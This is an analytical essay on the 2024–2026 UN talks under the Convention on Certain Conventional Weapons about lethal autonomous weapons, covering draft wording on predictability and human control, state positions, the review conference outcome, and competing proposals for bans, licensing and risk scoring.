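States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) tried to agree on "elements of an instrument", meaning passages that a treaty or a weaker document could use. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December of that year, described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention.

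According to the ICRC, the July 2026 draft prohibited using autonomous weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. It also required their targeting functions to be adequately predictable and reliable, and their operation to be traceable and explainable.

Delegations disputed these words in the final week. The automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, had removed the word "adequate" because delegations found it ambiguous, and had added that a weapon's effects, as well as its operation, must be predictable. Russia replied that nobody had defined predictability, traceability or explainability, and that it could not agree to the terms without knowing what they meant in practice.

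Pakistan's delegate gave the best defence of the wording, arguing that a weapon has to be predictable because people can judge whether an attack will be lawful only if they can anticipate what the weapon will do. It also has to be reliable, meaning that it consistently behaves as they anticipate. Its actions have to be traceable and explainable because otherwise investigators could not find out who is responsible if something goes wrong.

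Russia nevertheless had a point, because no complex weapon is perfectly predictable, as Wallach observed. Without a word like "adequate", the requirement either forbids all complex weapons or means less than it appears to. In a separate United Nations transcript, another delegation suggested that a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgment. That is more sensible than an unqualified requirement, but it again leaves open how predictable and explainable a system must be.

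The United States objected to the proposed ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. Its delegate was willing to refer to both anticipating and limiting effects, but opposed a new prohibition, arguing that existing rules already prohibit such weapons. The overlap is only partial, because Article 51(4) refers to limiting a weapon's effects but not to anticipating them. The proposed wording would put more emphasis on foresight, the part of control that neural networks make hardest.

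The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. In den Bosch summarised the agreement a few days later at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said it included a requirement of control and human judgment, and measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. These measures, he said, rest on a requirement that the weapon's use and anticipated effects "in different circumstances can be understood". His summary mentions neither predictability nor reliability. Requiring only understanding would be weaker than requiring either of these, since a commander may understand that her munition hits one lorry in every twenty attacks. Austria's delegate complained that a few countries had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

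The chair clarified that a weapon's classification depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. According to a United Nations transcript from the last day, he also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class of targets and the machine selects which objects to attack, the weapon falls within the description. A swarm that hunts for any tank in an area would therefore count, even if its operators first spotted a brigade there.

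States that agree on a text can still disagree about what it requires. Turkey accepted the report on the understanding that it creates no new obligations. Turkey also said the wording on human control doesn't require constant direct control, and that a weapon may act autonomously within limits a person has approved beforehand. On that reading, a commander who draws a box on a map and launches a munition may have exercised all the control the text requires, though campaigners want "meaningful human control" to require much more.

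### The review conference in November

The report went to the CCW's review conference, which opened on 16 November and ended early on the 21st. By August more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. In October a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a resolution calling for negotiations. According to A News, the ICRC said 163 states supported this call.

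The resolution did not bind the conference, where a single country could block a decision. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting formal negotiations. Khaama Press, relaying a Reuters report, says that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate".

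The conference settled on weaker wording, giving the experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument. They will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. According to Alabama Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that one could take a more pessimistic view. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

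In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three organisations campaigning for a treaty argue that armies are already testing and deploying autonomous weapons, and that governments should set limits before their use becomes normal. They worry about indiscriminate attacks, biased software and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable. Austria, which also supports a treaty, adds that without common rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way.

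Russia told the preparatory meeting that the laws of war already apply in full to weapons with AI. It saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions, expected autonomous weapons to make it easier to protect people in war, and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. Turkey did not want the talks to produce a binding treaty or require companies to share source code and training data.

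Russia is right that the law already forbids weapons that nobody can aim. But the law sets no limit on how often a weapon may miss, and it allows autonomous weapons that target soldiers. The hope that autonomous weapons will protect civilians is a poor reason to have no new rules, because a treaty could allow weapons that have been shown to do so in trials.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the CCW so that no single country could veto it. States did this for the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. An autonomous weapons treaty without those three might still influence what their allies buy, but it would not bind the countries developing many of the weapons.

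### The moral argument behind each policy

Governments can adopt a policy for several reasons, but each policy makes the most sense under a particular view of what is wrong with unreliable weapons. The table shows how six policies apply to two of the missions discussed earlier.

| Policy | Moral argument it relies on | Munitions against armour in an empty border zone | A machine that attacks soldiers in a trench |
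| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban all autonomous weapons | Machines must never decide to kill, or someone must be to blame for every wrongful death | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Ban those that target people | Respect and mercy, or the danger to people who surrender | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Ban unpredictable ones | Using force is reckless if nobody can foresee its effects | Allowed, since the zone limits the effects | Allowed only if trials show whom it will shoot |
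| Apply existing law only | Each attack is right or wrong in its own circumstances | Allowed with feasible precautions | Allowed if it can spare the wounded and those who surrender |
| License weapons for particular missions | Some failures are tolerable if the risk is low and fair | Allowed after trials | Allowed after much harder trials |
| Score the risk | Expected benefits can justify some expected harm | Probably allowed | Depends on the score |

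A total ban on autonomous weapons is hard to defend on grounds of unreliability, because it would also forbid the guns that protect ships from missiles. Its supporters need either an objection that applies even to a perfectly reliable weapon or a practical reason to think narrower rules would fail. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people can appeal to people with very different views. Sparrow could accept it out of respect for the people targeted, while someone who cares only about the number of deaths could accept it because she distrusts the software.

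### Bans, licences and risk scores

Simpson and Müller's advice to governments is "Regulate; don't ban". A licence based on their tolerance level could allow a country to use autonomous munitions to defend a cleared border zone, but not to send them into a town.

The history of cluster munitions suggests two weaknesses in licensing weapons on the basis of trials. Tests of the M85 produced a misleading failure rate, and the Pentagon relaxed its own standard when it became inconvenient. A licence would be more credible if foreign inspectors could check the trials, but governments have a legitimate reason to refuse, because an enemy who learns that a munition fails at dusk, or when a vehicle carries a high load, knows how to defeat it.

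A ban avoids arguments about acceptable failure rates, but it may be hard to enforce. Inspectors can recognise an anti-personnel mine by looking at it, but they cannot tell from a drone's hardware whether it waits for an operator's approval, and a software update could quickly change that. The experts' decision to classify weapons by capability helps a little, because an army could not escape the rules by saying it normally leaves the autonomous mode off. It would still be hard to prove after an attack which mode the drone had been in.

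Blanchard and colleagues propose a third approach, which borrows methods from the study of climate change. They first estimate the size of a risk using four factors: the hazard, such as the weapon's warhead and autonomy; who is exposed to it; how vulnerable those people are; and the existing safeguards. Then they place the weapon in a grid with five levels of severity and five ranges of probability. Each cell has a rating of negligible, low, high or extreme.

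Their grid is only an illustration, but it seriously understates the risk of improbable but grave harms. It puts any harm with a probability below 20 per cent in the first column, where it rates serious harm as negligible and even major harm as only low. An automatic launch system with a 10 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war would therefore count as a low risk. Dividing the columns into narrower probability ranges would fix this.

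They would not settle whether the probability should refer to a single strike or a whole campaign. Suppose a munition has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly killing someone in each strike, and the grid treats such a death as serious harm. The risk is then negligible for a single strike but extreme for a campaign of 200 independent strikes, where the chance of at least one such death is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. A ministry that wanted approval would describe the risk per strike because that gives the lower rating.

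The proposal by Blanchard and colleagues deals better with ignorance because it would have regulators record whether strong, medium or weak knowledge supports each estimate. If the knowledge is weak, a low probability of hitting the wrong target can count as much as a higher probability that rests on strong knowledge. A ministry could then improve a weapon's rating by testing it more.

After rating the risk, a community has to decide how much of it to accept. Blanchard and colleagues suggest using a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

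weight = (*I* × *W*₁) / (*C* × *W*₂)

*I* is how seriously the weapon interferes with a principle, such as distinction, and *C* is how important the military aim is in the particular case. *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the general importance of the principle and of the aim. A higher result means a stronger case for protecting the principle. Suppose *W*₁ and *W*₂ are both 4 and *C* is 2. If the interference is 1 over an empty desert and 4 over a market road, the results are 0.5 and 2 respectively.

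The proposed formula comes without real numbers, since people could fairly call them arbitrary. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* helps explain a deeper problem. The laws of war are already a compromise between military necessity and humanity, so weighing distinction against military advantage counts the advantage twice. Even a very important aim doesn't make an indiscriminate attack lawful. The formula could help states choose among lawful uses or decide how many precautions to require, but it should not excuse an attack that Article 51(4) forbids.

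Blanchard and colleagues want a forum of governments, armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations to decide how much risk is acceptable, though they admit it is hard to say who belongs to the relevant community. The people who live beside the market road have the most at stake. The ICRC and campaigners may speak for them in Geneva, and so may their own government, if they have one that cares about them, but none of these can approve or refuse an attack.

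### Who has to prove what

*Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* distinguishes claims about particular autonomous weapons from claims about all of them. It argues that anyone who wants to deploy a particular model must show, in tests that realistically copy its intended use, that it can comply with the laws of war. According to the article, many designs that rely on machine learning will probably fail, at least for now, and ethicists should resist pressure to make the tests easier.

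The claim that every possible autonomous weapon must break the law is much easier to refute, because one counterexample is enough. The article's example is an uncrewed fighter that attacks enemy aircraft inside a zone closed to civilian traffic. Pilots in modern air combat can hardly surrender except by bailing out, so the article concludes that the fighter may attack anyone flying in the zone. That conclusion is too strong, because airliners sometimes fly where they shouldn't. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. But a navy or air force could reduce that danger, and the example is good enough to show that not every autonomous weapon must be unlawful.

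States may be right to ban a whole class of weapons even if some uses are harmless. The landmine treaty forbids even a well-marked minefield that no civilian ever enters. States accepted this because a simple ban is easier to follow than a rule with exceptions, and because mines had killed so many civilians. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons that target people can make the same argument, but they need evidence that harmless uses are rare or that armies would abuse an exception for them.

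The article puts the burden of proof on supporters of a ban when their arguments don't rest on the laws of war, because governments have a duty to defend their citizens. Asking Ukraine, Taiwan or South Korea to give up a valuable weapon means asking their people to accept a risk. The countries that left the landmine treaty reasoned similarly. The article concludes that an argument for a ban must rest on values as widely shared as national defence, and on standards that people also apply to other weapons.

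That is a fair demand to make of someone who wants to disarm a threatened country. It is less convincing as a general rule, because the weapon also endangers people whom its owner has no duty to defend. A farmer in the border district could say that he also faces a risk, and that the army, unlike him, can test the munition. So for a particular mission, the burden should fall on the state that wants to use the weapon, however good its reasons for fighting.

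The CCW decides by consensus, so supporters of new rules have to persuade every government, while a government can build the weapons without persuading anyone. The experts could change this in the next two years, without agreeing on a failure rate, by proposing that states test an autonomous weapon for each mission before using it and test it again after any change to the software or the mission. Each state could give outsiders some way to check by reporting which missions it has approved and how many trials it ran, while keeping secret the conditions in which the weapon fails.
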